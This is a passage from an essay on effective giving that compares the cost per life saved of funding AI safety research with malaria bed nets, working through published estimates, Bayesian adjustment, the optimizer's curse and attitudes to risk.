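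The $3,000 estimate is the right figure for a donor who wants to save as many life-years as possible, because someone who took this gamble many times would pay that much for each life-year saved. The $9,200 estimate weights the good and bad cases equally, although the good case yields ten times as many life-years. Lewis's headline figure therefore makes the work look about three times as expensive as it is, but even $3,000 is more than 30 times the price of a life-year saved through nets.

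### A range from $16 to $12,000

Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* that saving a life through AI safety costs $16 to $12,000. They made the estimate to compare AI safety with their own field, preparing to produce food without sunlight after a nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption. They had no obvious motive to overstate the value of AI safety, and they concluded that work on food was better value, at $0.20 to $400 per life for losses of about a tenth of the world's food supply.

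Their AI model multiplies uncertain inputs together. With the average of each one, it works like this:

- **Risk:** AI has a chance of about 5.4% of causing an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years. This blends an estimate of 8% with the product of two others, a 16% risk from all causes and AI's 26% share of it.
- **Effect of more work:** The field has 500 researchers by the time AI becomes dangerous, and doubling their work would prevent another 3% of the bad outcomes. The first extra researcher achieves about 1.4 times as much as the average of the next 500.
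- **Recruitment:** Each new researcher eventually adds 2.3 people to the field, counting themselves.
- **Cost:** A career costs $6 million.

One more career then lowers the risk by about ten in a million:

**5.4% × (3% ÷ 500) × 1.4 × 2.3 ≈ 0.001%**

If a catastrophe kills 9 billion people, as the paper assumes, the career saves about 94,000 lives at $64 each. This estimate again uses the doubling model, with total spending of $3 billion (500 careers at $6 million) and a bonus for recruitment. Denkenberger and colleagues concede that the bonus may be too generous, because somebody has to pay the recruits. Without the bonus, the cost per life is about $150.

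The $64 figure is much closer to the bottom of the published range than to the top. If the range covers 90% of the possibilities, and costs follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the median cost per life is about $440. AI safety then costs less than $5,500 per life in about nine cases out of ten. But three-quarters of the lives it is expected to save come from the tenth of cases in which each dollar saves the most lives, so a donor who relies on the average is relying mostly on those cases.

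The range of $16 to $12,000 per life also seems to be out of date. The paper's results table gives the share of humanity's future that a dollar protects. Multiplied by 9 billion people, that share implies a cost of $11 to $5,600 per life. The older range had already appeared in a companion paper by Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, so the later paper probably kept it after its inputs changed. Both papers use versions of the same AI model, so a donor should count them as one estimate.

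Nine billion is also too many people for a donor who counts only people alive today. On average, about 4 billion of today's people would be alive at a random point in the next century. Using that number, the published range becomes $36 to $27,000 per life.

The more recent *Introducing Impact List* presents a website that ranks philanthropists by the lives their donations save. The site puts the cost of AI safety at $1.2 million for each one-in-a-million reduction in the risk, or $150 per life if 8 billion people would die. In the discussion, one of the researchers behind the food papers gave their median as $2.5 million, or about $310 per life, and called this "pretty good agreement". The agreement is weak confirmation, because the site's creator relies heavily on language models to synthesise existing estimates, many of them by effective altruists.

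The same researcher now thinks the field will spend much more than $3 billion. At $3 billion, the average inputs give a cost of $165 per life, assuming 8 billion deaths and no recruitment bonus. The cost per life rises in proportion to total spending, and matches the $5,500 per life for nets at about $100 billion.

### Two estimates from April 2026

In April 2026 a writer on the forum LessWrong estimated how much human life a year of AI safety research saves, giving both a deliberately low figure and a best guess.

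| Input | Low estimate | Best guess |
|---|---|---|
| Years each person has left | 40 | 60 |
| When extinction would happen | In 30 years | In 10 years |
| Life-years at stake | 83 billion | About 500 billion |
| What the whole field achieves | 1% chance of a 1% cut in the risk | 50% chance of a 5% cut |
| Work needed | 10,000 people for 20 years | 2,500 people for 5 years |
| **Life-years saved by one person's work for a year** | **About 40** | **About 1 million** |

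The best guess includes about 89 billion life-years from population growth. Without them, a year of work saves about 830,000 life-years. If a researcher costs $250,000 a year, as in the earlier estimate of the field's spending, a life-year costs 30 cents on this adjusted best guess and $6,000 on the low estimate. These costs differ by a factor of 20,000, even though both are based on the same writer's inputs.

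The writer considered the low estimate, about one life saved per year of work, only slightly worse than donating £3,000 a year to effective health charities. That comparison may be fair for someone who can offer either a year of work or £3,000, but it is misleading for a donor, who would have to pay the researcher's $250,000 and could save about 45 lives by spending it on nets instead.

The best guess multiplies the life-years at stake by the 5% cut in extinction risk without first multiplying by the chance of extinction. This is correct only if the cut is 5 percentage points or if extinction is certain without the work. If the work removes 5% of a 10% risk, the cost is ten times as high as estimated.

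The 30-cent estimate also assumes that the next researcher will achieve as much as the field's average member. A commenter on *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* objected to the same assumption in an older estimate, arguing that a field of 500 people probably has much more than half the chance of success that 1,000 would have. If every doubling of the field since the first researcher helped equally, the average member of a 2,500-person field achieved about eight times as much as the next one will. This correction and the previous one raise the best guess from 30 cents to about $24 per life-year, so nets cost only about four times as much.

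#### The student's calculator

In the same month, a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania published the career calculator whose default is a 5% cut in risk per doubling. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* sets out the reasoning, in which someone graduating in 2029 would have about 3.6 working years before AI overtakes human researchers. Because beginners produce less than the average researcher, those years count as 1.7 average researcher-years, out of roughly 15,000 for the whole field. The calculator then multiplies the result by 30%, because someone else might have done the job nearly as well. The student calls the 30% a judgement but offers some evidence that it is above zero: applications to one large training programme are growing by 80% a year, while the number of people who end up doing research is growing by 25%.

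If the risk of catastrophe is 0.75%, the career is worth as much as $13.6 million in donations to GiveWell's charities, or 3,400 lives at the calculator's $4,000 per life. The calculator counts about 90 billion people, of whom only 8 billion are alive now. The rest belong to future generations of 3.3 billion births each, and each generation has a 2% chance that something other than AI ends humanity. The calculator halves the number of future people because a catastrophe might not be permanent.

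If only the 8 billion people alive today count, the career saves about 300 lives and is worth $1.2 million in donations. Paying for 3.6 years of work at $250,000 a year costs $900,000, or about $3,000 per life, which is still cheaper than nets, but by less than a factor of two. Using the superforecasters' 0.38% risk instead of 0.75% raises the cost to about $5,900 per life, making nets slightly cheaper.

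In May the student added two corrections. The post had attributed the 0.75% to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, but a member of the group pointed out that its 2022 estimate was 25%. The post had also cited a January 2026 Samotsvety forecast of when human-level AI would arrive, which doesn't exist; the real one dates from January 2023. The student had used an AI model to find sources, probably hadn't checked the 0.75%, and warned that other numbers were likely to be wrong too. The student left the text unchanged and now endorses it only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

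Correcting the risk estimate multiplies the number of lives saved by 33, which more than offsets the effect of excluding people not yet born. The career then saves about 10,000 people alive today at a cost of $90 each, or about $180 each if the catastrophe kills half of humanity.

### How large a reduction would match nets

A donor can avoid all these models by working backwards from the price of health aid. At $5,500 per life, $1 billion spent on nets saves about 182,000 people. To save as many of the 8.3 billion people alive today, $1 billion spent on AI safety must lower everyone's risk of death by:

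**182,000 ÷ 8.3 billion ≈ 0.0022 percentage points**

This is the break-even risk reduction. For the donor's $1 million, it is a thousandth as large, or about one in 46 million.

The break-even is higher when measured in life-years. If each child saved by a net gains 60 years, $1 billion buys 10.9 million life-years. With Bostrom's average of 40 remaining years per person, the world's population has 332 billion life-years left, and the break-even is about 0.0033 percentage points. With the 48 years from the population table, it is 0.0027 percentage points.

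The break-even falls as saving a life through health aid becomes more expensive. It is 0.0013 percentage points at $9,500 per life, the strict donor's figure, which excludes unborn children and allows for transformative AI. It is about 0.0006 percentage points at the threshold price of nearly $19,000.

Two effective altruists made a similar calculation for Open Philanthropy. They assumed $500 million would roughly double everything it had spent on AI safety. At $5,000 per life, the same money would save 100,000 children, so to break even, the doubling had to lower the risk of extinction by 0.00125 percentage points. One of them then guessed at the actual reduction using four numbers: an 80% chance of human-level AI in our lifetimes, a 5% chance that it leads to a catastrophe, a 10% chance that the catastrophe kills everyone, and 1% of the problem solved by the grants. Multiplying these gives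 0.004 percentage points, about three times the break-even figure. The other thought the 5% and the 10% were too low, but agreed that the case was unclear with those numbers.

The table puts the published estimates on one scale, the reduction in risk that each implies for $1 billion of spending. It assumes that everyone alive today is still alive when the catastrophe happens.

| Estimate | Fall in risk per $1 billion (percentage points) | Compared with the 0.0022 needed |
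|---|---|---|
| Lewis | 0.0001 | 22 times too small |
| LessWrong, low estimate | 0.0002 | 11 times too small |
| Calculator, 0.75% risk | 0.004 | 2 times as large |
| Doubling Open Philanthropy's grants | 0.008 | 4 times as large |
| LessWrong, best guess with both corrections | 0.01 | 5 times as large |
| Lifland | 0.033 | 15 times as large |
| Denkenberger and colleagues, median | 0.04 | 18 times as large |
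| *Introducing Impact List* | 0.083 | 38 times as large |
| Calculator, 25% risk | 0.14 | 64 times as large |

Most of the nine estimates favour AI safety, but they are not all independent. Several reuse the same forecasts of risk, and most of the people who made the estimates were already interested in AI safety.

### Where health aid wins

The next table shows the cost of saving a life for a range of risks and relative reductions in risk per $1 billion, if the catastrophe comes soon and kills all 8.3 billion people. "Nets" marks the cells in which nets, at $5,500 per life saved, are cheaper.

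| Chance that AI kills everyone | $1 billion removes 0.001% of the risk | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | $3 million (nets) | $300,000 (nets) | $30,000 (nets) | $3,000 |
| 1% | $1.2 million (nets) | $120,000 (nets) | $12,000 (nets) | $1,200 |
| 5% | $240,000 (nets) | $24,000 (nets) | $2,400 | $240 |
| 10% | $120,000 (nets) | $12,000 (nets) | $1,200 | $120 |
| 25% | $48,000 (nets) | $4,800 | $480 | $48 |

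In the two cells at $12,000, nets save a life for less than AI safety work if the donor prices health aid at $5,500 or $9,500 per life, but not at the threshold price of nearly $19,000.

Lewis's inputs belong in the 1% row and the 0.01% column. Lifland's belong in the 10% row, about halfway between the last two columns. The donor can use the doubling model to choose a column. If each doubling of effort removes 5% of the risk, $1 billion removes about 1% when the field has spent $7 billion in total, and about 0.1% when it has spent $70 billion. If each doubling removes only 1%, the totals for those two columns are $1.4 billion and $14 billion.

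#### Which inputs change the winner

Lifland's estimate of $375 per life would have to be about 15 times higher before nets, at $5,500, were cheaper. Changing either main input alone could raise it that much. The risk would have to be below 0.7% instead of 10%, or removing 1% of the risk would have to cost more than $44 billion instead of $3 billion. The superforecasters' estimate of the risk is below 0.7%. Starting from Lewis's figures, AI safety is cheaper per life than nets if the risk is above 24%, or if removing 1% of it costs less than about $4 billion.

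The remaining inputs matter less:

- **Date:** A catastrophe in 30 years instead of now raises the price by a third. In 60 years it nearly triples the price.
- **Share killed:** The price doubles if a takeover kills half of humanity.
- **Unit:** Counting life-years instead of lives favours nets by a factor of about 1.2 to 1.5.
- **Price of health aid:** The range from $3,500 for vitamin A to nearly $19,000 for the strict donor's marginal net is a factor of five.

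None of these changes can reverse a 15-fold gap alone, but several moderate ones together can. If the risk is a third of Lifland's estimate, if removing 1% of it costs three times as much, and if a takeover kills half of humanity, the cost per life saved rises 18-fold to about $6,800, which is more than it costs to save a life with bed nets.

Work to prevent extinction may also prevent smaller disasters. A commenter on Lewis's post, using engineered pandemics as an example, wouldn't have been surprised if this benefit made the work ten times as valuable. The benefit is probably smaller for AI, unless an AI catastrophe is very unlikely.

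### Thorstad's objections without future lives

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that longtermists have overestimated the value of preventing extinction by many orders of magnitude. He criticizes calculations that include future generations, so most of his argument doesn't apply to a donor who counts only people alive today, though parts of it still do.

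The objection about **cumulative risk** concerns how long a reduction lasts. Bostrom argued that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives, if humanity could otherwise last a billion years. Thorstad replies that this cut is larger than it sounds. For humanity to have even that small a chance of lasting a billion years, the risk in every century must fall to between one and two in a million. Nobody alive today can control the risk in distant centuries.

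A donor who counts only present people needs the reduction in risk to last for decades at most, but even that can be too much to assume. Suppose that AI poses a 0.2% risk every year for 50 years, and that a project makes the systems of the next five years 1% safer without affecting later ones. The project removes about 0.01 percentage points of risk. Applying the 1% to all 50 years would overstate the reduction tenfold. Lewis avoids this mistake by estimating the cost of each year's reduction separately. Lifland assumes that 30 years of spending lowers a whole century's risk, which is reasonable only if most of the danger comes from a single transition to powerful AI.

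High **background risk** makes it less valuable to reduce any one risk, Thorstad points out, because people saved from one catastrophe may die in another. He considers a $250 billion programme that removes 1% of the risk from biological threats. Under one model of those threats, the programme costs $31 to $1,600 per life-year if humanity otherwise survives for a million years. If the total risk of extinction is 20% per century, most of that future never happens, and the cost per life-year is about 400 times as high. His formula divides the benefit by roughly the square of the total risk, or by the total risk if the programme helps only in the present century.

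Almost none of this affects the strict donor. A 20% risk per century would cut the average person's remaining life from 48 years to about 45. It would shorten the life of a child saved by a bed net by a similar proportion, so the comparison hardly changes. A higher AI risk makes AI safety more valuable to this donor. Background risk matters only if another catastrophe is likely very soon. A donor who pays for work against AI takeover, but sees a 25% chance that an AI-designed pandemic will kill everyone first, should reduce the estimated benefit by about a quarter.

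Thorstad's remaining objection is about population dynamics. Longtermists often assume that the future population will be as large as the Earth or the galaxy could support, while demographers expect birth rates to stay low. In one projection he cites, only 20 to 30 billion people are still to be born. The student's original calculator is open to this objection because it assumes 3.3 billion births in every generation. If it used 20 to 30 billion future people instead, and still halved that number because a catastrophe might not be permanent, its total would fall from 90 billion to about 20 billion. The objection doesn't apply to an estimate that counts only people alive today.

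One of Thorstad's smaller complaints, that multiplying separately averaged inputs gives the wrong answer when the inputs depend on each other, applies fully here. In his case, a riskier future also has fewer people in it, while in the donor's case, the chance of a catastrophe may depend on how hard it is to make AI safe. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the problem is hard, in which case the risk is 20% and $1 billion removes 1% of it, and a 50% chance that it is easy, in which case the risk is 2% and $1 billion removes 10% of it. Either way, the money lowers the risk by 0.2 percentage points. But multiplying the average risk of 11% by the average cut of 5.5% gives 0.6 percentage points, three times too much. A donor who takes a risk estimate from pessimists and a tractability estimate from optimists makes the same mistake, and can avoid it by choosing the row and the column of the grid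 together.

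## Weighing a speculative estimate against a measured one

Suppose a donor estimates that saving a life costs $400 through AI safety, close to Lifland's figure, and $5,500 through nets. AI safety then looks about 14 times better, and $1 million should save 2,500 people instead of about 180. But much of the $5,500 estimate is based on surveys and field studies, while the $400 estimate depends on a guess about how much spending reduces risk. The donor has to decide whether this difference in evidence should affect the choice.

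### Karnofsky's argument

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, thinks a speculative estimate should be discounted more than a measured one. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), he imagines someone who could save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but who guesses wildly that spending $1,000 on medical research would save two people. Someone who compared only the two estimates would have to fund the research and let the child drown.

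Restaurant reviews show why a speculative estimate shouldn't be taken at face value. Most people would trust a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars over one with three reviews averaging 5, because three reviews are weak evidence that a restaurant is exceptional. The website BeerAdvocate accounts for this by adding ten imaginary reviews to every beer, each at the site's average of 3.66. The same method would give the restaurant with three reviews a score of 3.97 and the one with 200 reviews a score of 4.70.

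Karnofsky wants donors to treat charities in the same way. Before seeing any estimate, a donor already has some idea of how much good a donation usually does, which statisticians call a prior. The donor should combine the prior with the new estimate and give more weight to whichever is more precise:

**weight on the estimate = (spread of the prior)² ÷ [(spread of the prior)² + (typical error of the estimate)²]**

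The weight not given to the estimate goes to the prior. In Karnofsky's illustration, the prior is 0 with a spread of 1, and the estimate is 10. The donor should expect 5 if the estimate's typical error is also 1, but only 0.1 if it is 10. Dario Amodei, now of Anthropic, worked out the mathematics of this adjustment for GiveWell.

### A worked example

To apply this to the $400 and $5,500 estimates, suppose the donor's prior is that a typical project saves a life for $50,000, and that about 95% of projects cost between $5,000 and $500,000 per life. The estimate for nets is typically wrong by about 25%, and the AI safety estimate by a factor of ten. These errors multiply the cost, so they are easiest to measure in powers of ten. On that scale, the prior has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the typical errors are 0.1 for nets and 1 for AI safety.

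The AI safety estimate gets a weight of 0.25 ÷ 1.25, or 20%. Moving 20% of the way from $50,000 to $400 on a logarithmic scale gives a price of about $19,000. The estimate for nets gets a weight of 96%, so their price rises only from $5,500 to about $6,000. Nets now look about three times as cost-effective as AI safety.

These are medians, so the true cost of saving a life is equally likely to be higher or lower. A donor who wants to save the most lives on average should also account for the chance that AI safety costs far less than $19,000 per life, which lowers its estimate to about $11,000. That is still more than nets cost, but less than twice as much.

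The result depends heavily on the prior. The next table shows the prices that matter for the average number of lives saved when the typical price stays at $50,000 and only how much projects vary changes.

| Range that covers 95% of projects | AI safety, adjusted | Nets, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 to $500,000 | $11,000 | $5,800 |
| $1,600 to $1.6 million | $3,400 | $5,600 |
| $500 to $5 million | $1,200 | $5,500 |

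A typical error of 25% may also be too low for nets. GiveWell's range for its DRC grant, from 5.4 to 20.8 times its benchmark, implies that estimates are typically off by a factor of about 2.7. With the narrowest prior in the table, an error that large would raise the price of nets to nearly $11,000, almost the same as the price of AI safety. But this adjustment probably counts some of the scepticism twice, because GiveWell already marks down key inputs in its models.

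### Where the prior comes from

One objection is that a sceptical prior presupposes the answer. On the narrowest prior in the table, the chance that any given project saves lives for $400 or less each is below one in 50,000. A donor who starts with that prior has nearly ruled out AI safety being that cheap before looking at the evidence. AI safety might also be unusually cheap per life saved because a single success could save everyone alive. No health programme protects 8 billion people at once, so experience with health programmes may be a poor guide.

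Karnofsky concedes that people can reasonably disagree about which past projects to compare with a new one, and he doesn't give a number for his own prior. He is sceptical because the more closely GiveWell examined cost-effectiveness estimates, the more unjustified optimism it found. According to GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, one of the most prominent sources of such estimates for aid had major problems.

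In the comments on Karnofsky's post, Toby Ord agreed that donors should adjust rough estimates but doubted that the usual bell curve, even on a logarithmic scale, fits every case. Some health programmes do harm, and some save more money than they cost. If very good projects are more common than the bell curve implies, donors should put more trust in an estimate that rates a project as very good. Another reader, David Barry, started from an estimate of $100 per life and assumed that it described a charity in the top 5%. The typical charity then saves a life for about $260 if the middle 95% of charities differ by a factor of ten, or about $4,500 if they differ by a factor of 10,000.

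A donor who claims to have no prior and takes the $400 at face value is in effect assuming that projects this good are about as common as any others. Everyday experience of how hard it is to achieve things counts against that. Karnofsky also objects to multiplying a rough estimate by 10% to be safe, because the donor can't tell whether the discount is the right size. Coverage Critic's *The optimizer's curse wrong way reductions* (2019), by a former GiveWell analyst, questions whether the Bayesian correction is much easier to get right than a flat discount. A reader of *How much do you believe your results* likewise concluded that how much to believe a result depends heavily on how one models the noise and the true differences between projects.

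The closest precedent is asteroid tracking, at about $12,500 per life on a generous estimate. That is well inside the narrow range, which suggests that protecting everyone at once doesn't automatically make a project cheap. But it is only one case, and the risk from asteroids was tiny. A prior somewhere between the first two rows of the table seems reasonable, and there the two causes are roughly equally cost-effective.

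More evidence would help if it were independent. If three unrelated methods each gave $400 with the same typical error, the adjusted price on the narrowest prior would fall from $11,000 to about $4,300, which is less than the price for nets. The published estimates can't provide that independence because too many of them share inputs.

GiveWell later proposed a simpler rule for donors who don't trust themselves to choose a prior. The donor sets a minimum estimated cost-effectiveness and, among the options that meet it, chooses the one with the strongest evidence rather than the highest estimate. If the minimum were one life saved per $10,000, nets and AI safety would both qualify, and the donor would choose nets.

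In 2011 Amodei doubted that he would ever have to choose in practice between a charity that reduces existential risk and one that relieves poverty. He argued that most of the technologies people feared were too distant and poorly understood for anyone to do much about them yet. If people did come to understand a danger well enough to counter it, he thought, the case for acting would be obvious without a detailed calculation. His claim that little can be done is much weaker for AI today, when researchers can study powerful systems directly. But they can do useful experiments without knowing how much risk those experiments remove, so the case for acting on AI safety still isn't obvious without a detailed calculation.

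### Picking the best of many guesses

People who pick the option with the highest estimate should also expect disappointment, even if none of the estimates is biased (Smith and Winkler, 2006, *The optimizer’s curse*). The highest estimate is usually one that happened to err upwards. In an example reproduced in *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a typical error of 1, but the highest estimate is 0.85 on average.

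The optimiser's curse can have a very large effect when estimates are as rough as those for AI safety. Suppose a donor considers ten AI safety projects, each of which really saves a life for $10,000, and the estimates are typically wrong by a factor of ten. The best-looking project will appear to cost about $290 per life. If the donor also considers ten health programmes with the same true price and a typical error of 25%, the best-looking one will appear to cost about $7,000. The donor would conclude that AI safety was more than 20 times better when the two were equally good. titotal's *The best cause will disappoint you* explains that the curse exaggerates the value of the winning option and favours options with more uncertain estimates.

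How much this matters depends on how the donor arrived at the $400. Someone who took the lowest of nine published estimates should discount it more than someone who took the middle one. There may also have been an earlier round of selection, because effective altruists considered many causes before many of them settled on AI safety. GiveWell also searches through many programmes, but its estimates have smaller errors, so luck has less influence on which programmes rank highest.

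Shrinking every estimate towards a good prior removes the optimizer's curse. If all the options had the same prior and the same typical error, this would lower the estimates without changing their order. Here the order can change because the errors differ so much.

### When one cause wins on opposite assumptions

Many people first took up AI safety to protect future generations. Some of them now argue that it is also the best cause for a donor who gives those generations no weight. In *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*, Lewis explains why such a claim should raise suspicion. He imagines Oliver saying that giving to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor replies that she cares about human welfare, Oliver argues that giving to the opera is also the best way to improve human welfare.

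It would be a remarkable coincidence if the opera were the best choice for both purposes. Even when two goals go together, the option that does most for one rarely does most for the other. Fit people tend to be good at both running and throwing, but the fastest runners aren't the best throwers. Training for one can hinder the other, and among the many good runners, at least one will probably throw better than the fastest runner. If Oliver already loved the opera, bias is a more likely explanation than coincidence.

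One LessWrong comment on *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* applies the warning to LessWrong itself. The commenter notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky created the site partly to persuade people that AI safety research was the best use of resources, and that much of the reasoning there reaches that conclusion wherever it starts. The commenter doesn't necessarily disagree with the conclusion, and someone else points out that a suspicious conclusion can still be right.

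Supporters of AI safety can reply that the two views converge because the same event would kill 8 billion living people and prevent all future generations from existing. A large enough risk of that event matters on almost any moral view. Lewis accepts that agreement is less surprising when two goals are closely linked, when there are few options, or when a few options are far better than the rest. It is also much less surprising for AI safety to be a good cause on both views than the best on both.

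For the reasons given in the reply, AI safety might stay near the top when future people no longer count, but its lead should still shrink enormously, and the best projects within it should change. The strict donor has almost none of the longtermist's reason to fund shelters that would let a few thousand survivors rebuild civilisation. On Bostrom's premises, the strict donor should also be much less willing to delay AI. Anyone who stops counting future generations but still recommends exactly the same projects probably hasn't thought the change through.

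Supporters of global health can make the same mistake. Lewis gives the example of claiming that fighting poverty is still the best use of money even if the far future matters most, and he admits he has made such arguments himself. His 2018 estimate for present people avoids the problem because the best health programmes ranked higher.

### Three kinds of caution

Even a donor who trusts the $400 estimate might prefer nets out of caution. That caution could be about bad outcomes for the world, having made no difference, or unknown probabilities, and these concerns can lead to different gifts. Spent on nets, the donor's $1 million would almost certainly save about 180 people. Spent on AI safety at $400 per life, it would have about a one in 3.2 million chance of saving 8 billion.

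A donor who dreads bad outcomes for the world should give extra weight to futures in which everyone dies. Counting each death in those futures twice raises the value of the AI safety gift from 2,500 lives to 5,000, or from 14 times the value of nets to more than 25 times.

The comparison changes greatly for a donor who hates the thought of having achieved nothing, and so gives less credit for each additional life that the gift itself saves. If the credit rises with the square root of the number saved, nets score about 13. AI safety scores about 89,000 if it succeeds, but only 0.03 after multiplying by the probability of success, so nets are more than 400 times better by this measure.

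A donor who dislikes unknown probabilities might judge each gift by the low end of its plausible range. If AI safety could easily be 100 times less effective than the estimate, the low end is 25 lives. At the pessimistic end of GiveWell's range for the DRC, nets cost about $12,200 per life and save about 80 people, so nets are again the better choice.

Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, argue that aversion to making no difference conflicts with simply wanting the world to be better. In one of their examples, each of two people can either save two lives for certain, while causing a small harm, or take a gamble that saves four lives or none. Exactly one gamble will succeed. If both people gamble, they are certain to save four lives in total, the same number as if both play safe, but without the two small harms. If the harm is small enough, people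 averse to making no difference will still play safe, although both can see that the result is worse.

AI safety could work in a similar way. Suppose 1,000 donors each fund a different approach, and exactly one approach will prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise kill everyone. Each donor has a 99.9% chance of achieving nothing, but together they are certain to succeed. If they all fund bed nets instead, to be sure of making a difference, nobody prevents the catastrophe.

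Greaves and colleagues show that aversion to unknown probabilities can lead to the same kind of result when people apply it to their own contribution. When people apply this aversion to the state of the world, it doesn't clearly favour nets, because the risk of extinction is already very uncertain and efforts to lower it needn't make it more uncertain. They don't claim that wanting to make a difference is wrong, and they suggest that it may express a wish for a meaningful life. That wish is understandable, but it isn't the strict donor's aim.

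In *Should longtermists recommend hastening*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that giving extra weight to the worst cases can even lead longtermists to recommend bringing extinction forward, since a long future might contain enormous suffering. This matters much less to a donor who counts only people alive today, unless those people might live through such a future. According to *Better difference-making views*, some other ways of defining the wish to make a difference could support risky projects even more strongly than expected value does.

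### How much caution changes the ranking

Buchak's *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving?* (2022) shows that attitudes to risk and ambiguity can change which organisation a donor should support and can justify dividing the money between organisations. Rethink Priorities has tried to quantify the effect, partly by using Buchak's theory of risk.

Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* begins with a choice between a 99% chance of saving 10 people and a 1% chance of saving 1,200. The second option saves more people on average, 12 instead of 9.9, but many people would choose the first. It then scores causes by the order of magnitude of the good they do per $1,000. Malaria nets score 1 under every attitude in the summary table. A risky project against existential risk, with benefits lasting 100 to 1,000 years, scores 3 on expected value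 alone. With a moderate aversion to making no difference, it scores −3, meaning much worse than doing nothing.

A donor doesn't have to be extremely cautious to turn down existential-risk projects. Someone who cares only about the average number of lives saved would choose any chance above 1% of saving 1,000 people over saving 10 for certain. In one of the models, a donor who requires at least a 3% chance to make that trade wouldn't fund any of the existential-risk projects that Rethink Priorities considered. The same caution can also count against health work. A campaign for road safety laws, with about a 24% chance of success, is roughly as good as bed nets on average, but a low to moderate aversion to having no impact at least halves its value relative to nets.

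A second study, published by Rethink Priorities in 2023, is closer to the strict donor's question. Rethink Priorities counted only people living in the next 120 to 180 years and compared nets with 12 invented projects costing $100 million each. It estimated that nets save 19 years of healthy life per $1,000, and that the nine projects it didn't label implausible would save between 13 and 844. A project would be about ten times as good as nets if it lowered existential risk by 0.015 percentage points per $1 billion.

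The $400 estimate implies a risk reduction of about 0.031 points per $1 billion, close to the figures for two of the study's projects, the "reliable" one and the "risky" one. Both have a 90% chance of affecting the risk. If there is an effect, the chance that it is good is 90% for the reliable project but only 55% for the risky one. A third project, the "long shot", has a larger average reduction but only a 20% chance of any effect, and a 55% chance that such an effect is good. The table converts the study's scores into approximate multiples of the value of nets.

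| Donor's attitude | Reliable (0.032 points) | Risky (0.035 points) | Long shot (0.069 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares only about expected value | 20 times nets | 22 times | 42 times |
| Slightly averse to making no difference | Roughly worthless | Worse than nothing | Worse than nothing |
| Strongly averse to unknown probabilities | 16 times | Nearly 10 times | Worse than nothing |
| Moderately averse to bad outcomes for the world | 2.5 times | 3 times | 6 times |

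The reliable and risky projects are almost equally good on average, but a cautious donor would treat them very differently because the risky one is much more likely to do harm. The choice of model also matters, since in another model of aversion to making no difference, the reliable project is still about four times as good as nets.

The last row is puzzling because Rethink Priorities concludes that aversion to bad outcomes makes work on existential risk more valuable relative to other causes, but in its own table the advantage over nets shrinks. One possible reason is that the model's bad outcomes include worlds in which hens and shrimp suffer immensely, so human extinction isn't the only disaster this donor wants to avoid.

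The strict donor should also lower the first row. The study's figures imply that about 1.2 trillion years of life are at stake over the period, but people alive today have about 360 billion years left if the catastrophe comes in five years. This reduces the reliable project's expected value from 20 times that of nets to about six times.

### Are the probabilities too small?

Critics sometimes compare the case for AI safety to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands a few dollars and threatens to harm a huge number of people if you refuse. However unlikely the threat is, the stranger can always name a number large enough to make paying look worthwhile. If the case for AI safety depends on the same reasoning, it is flawed.

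The chance that one donation prevents an AI catastrophe is tiny, but on most estimates the chance of the catastrophe itself is not. Even the superforecasters put it at 0.38%, and many researchers put it at several per cent or more. Greaves and colleagues make the same distinction about a donor who gives $1,000 to reduce the risk of extinction.

People accept small chances of this second kind all the time, and few would call either of the following examples a mugging. If one vote has a one in 10 million chance of deciding an election in a country of 100 million people, and a better government would be worth $1,000 to each person, the vote is worth $10,000 to the country on average. Or suppose a $1 billion research programme has a 10% chance of producing a vaccine that saves a million lives. If a $1 million donation buys a thousandth of that chance, the donation has only a one in 10,000 chance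 of making the difference, but it saves 100 lives on average.

Ignoring any chance below a fixed threshold, as some donors prefer to do, makes the decision depend on how the money is divided among donors. If the threshold is one in a million, a donor with $1 million would ignore the one in 3.2 million chance that AI safety offers, but a donor with $10 million would have about a one in 320,000 chance and would consider it. Ten donors with $1 million each would therefore all rule out AI safety, even though together they have as much money as the donor who would consider it.

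Counting only present lives also sets a minimum chance of success. A longtermist can justify spending money on a chance as small as the one in ten quadrillion in Thornley's example. The strict donor can justify giving $1 million to AI safety instead of nets only if the gift has at least the break-even chance of one in 46 million, however large the future might be.

Karnofsky answers the mugger by arguing that a bigger claim can deserve less weight. If the typical error is as large as the claim, his formula turns a claim of 10 into an expected value of 0.1, and a claim of 100 into 0.01. This result depends on errors that grow with the claim and could wipe out its whole value. In the worked example, where errors multiply the price by a typical factor, a lower estimated price always leads to a lower adjusted price, although much of the apparent advantage disappears.

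The comparison with voting and vaccines shows that a small chance can be worth taking, but it doesn't help the donor estimate how small the chance is. Voters can look up how close past elections were, and vaccine researchers know how often candidates fail in trials. Nobody has a record of AI catastrophes that donations prevented. If the chance is one in 320 million instead of one in 3.2 million, the $1 million saves 25 people on average, and nets would save about seven times as many.

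## What government cost-benefit tests show

Government agencies have a standard method for deciding how much to pay to prevent a death. Several researchers have applied it to AI and concluded that governments spend far too little on preventing a catastrophe, even if future generations count for nothing. But the method allows far more spending per death prevented than malaria nets require, so this conclusion doesn't show that the donor with $1 million should choose AI safety over nets.

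### Where $10 million a life comes from

The value of a statistical life is the amount a government will spend to prevent one expected death. Economists derive it from how people trade money against small risks of death. Suppose 10,000 workers each earn an extra $1,000 a year for jobs that add a one in 10,000 chance of dying that year. Together they earn an extra $10 million, and on average one of them dies from the added risk, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million.

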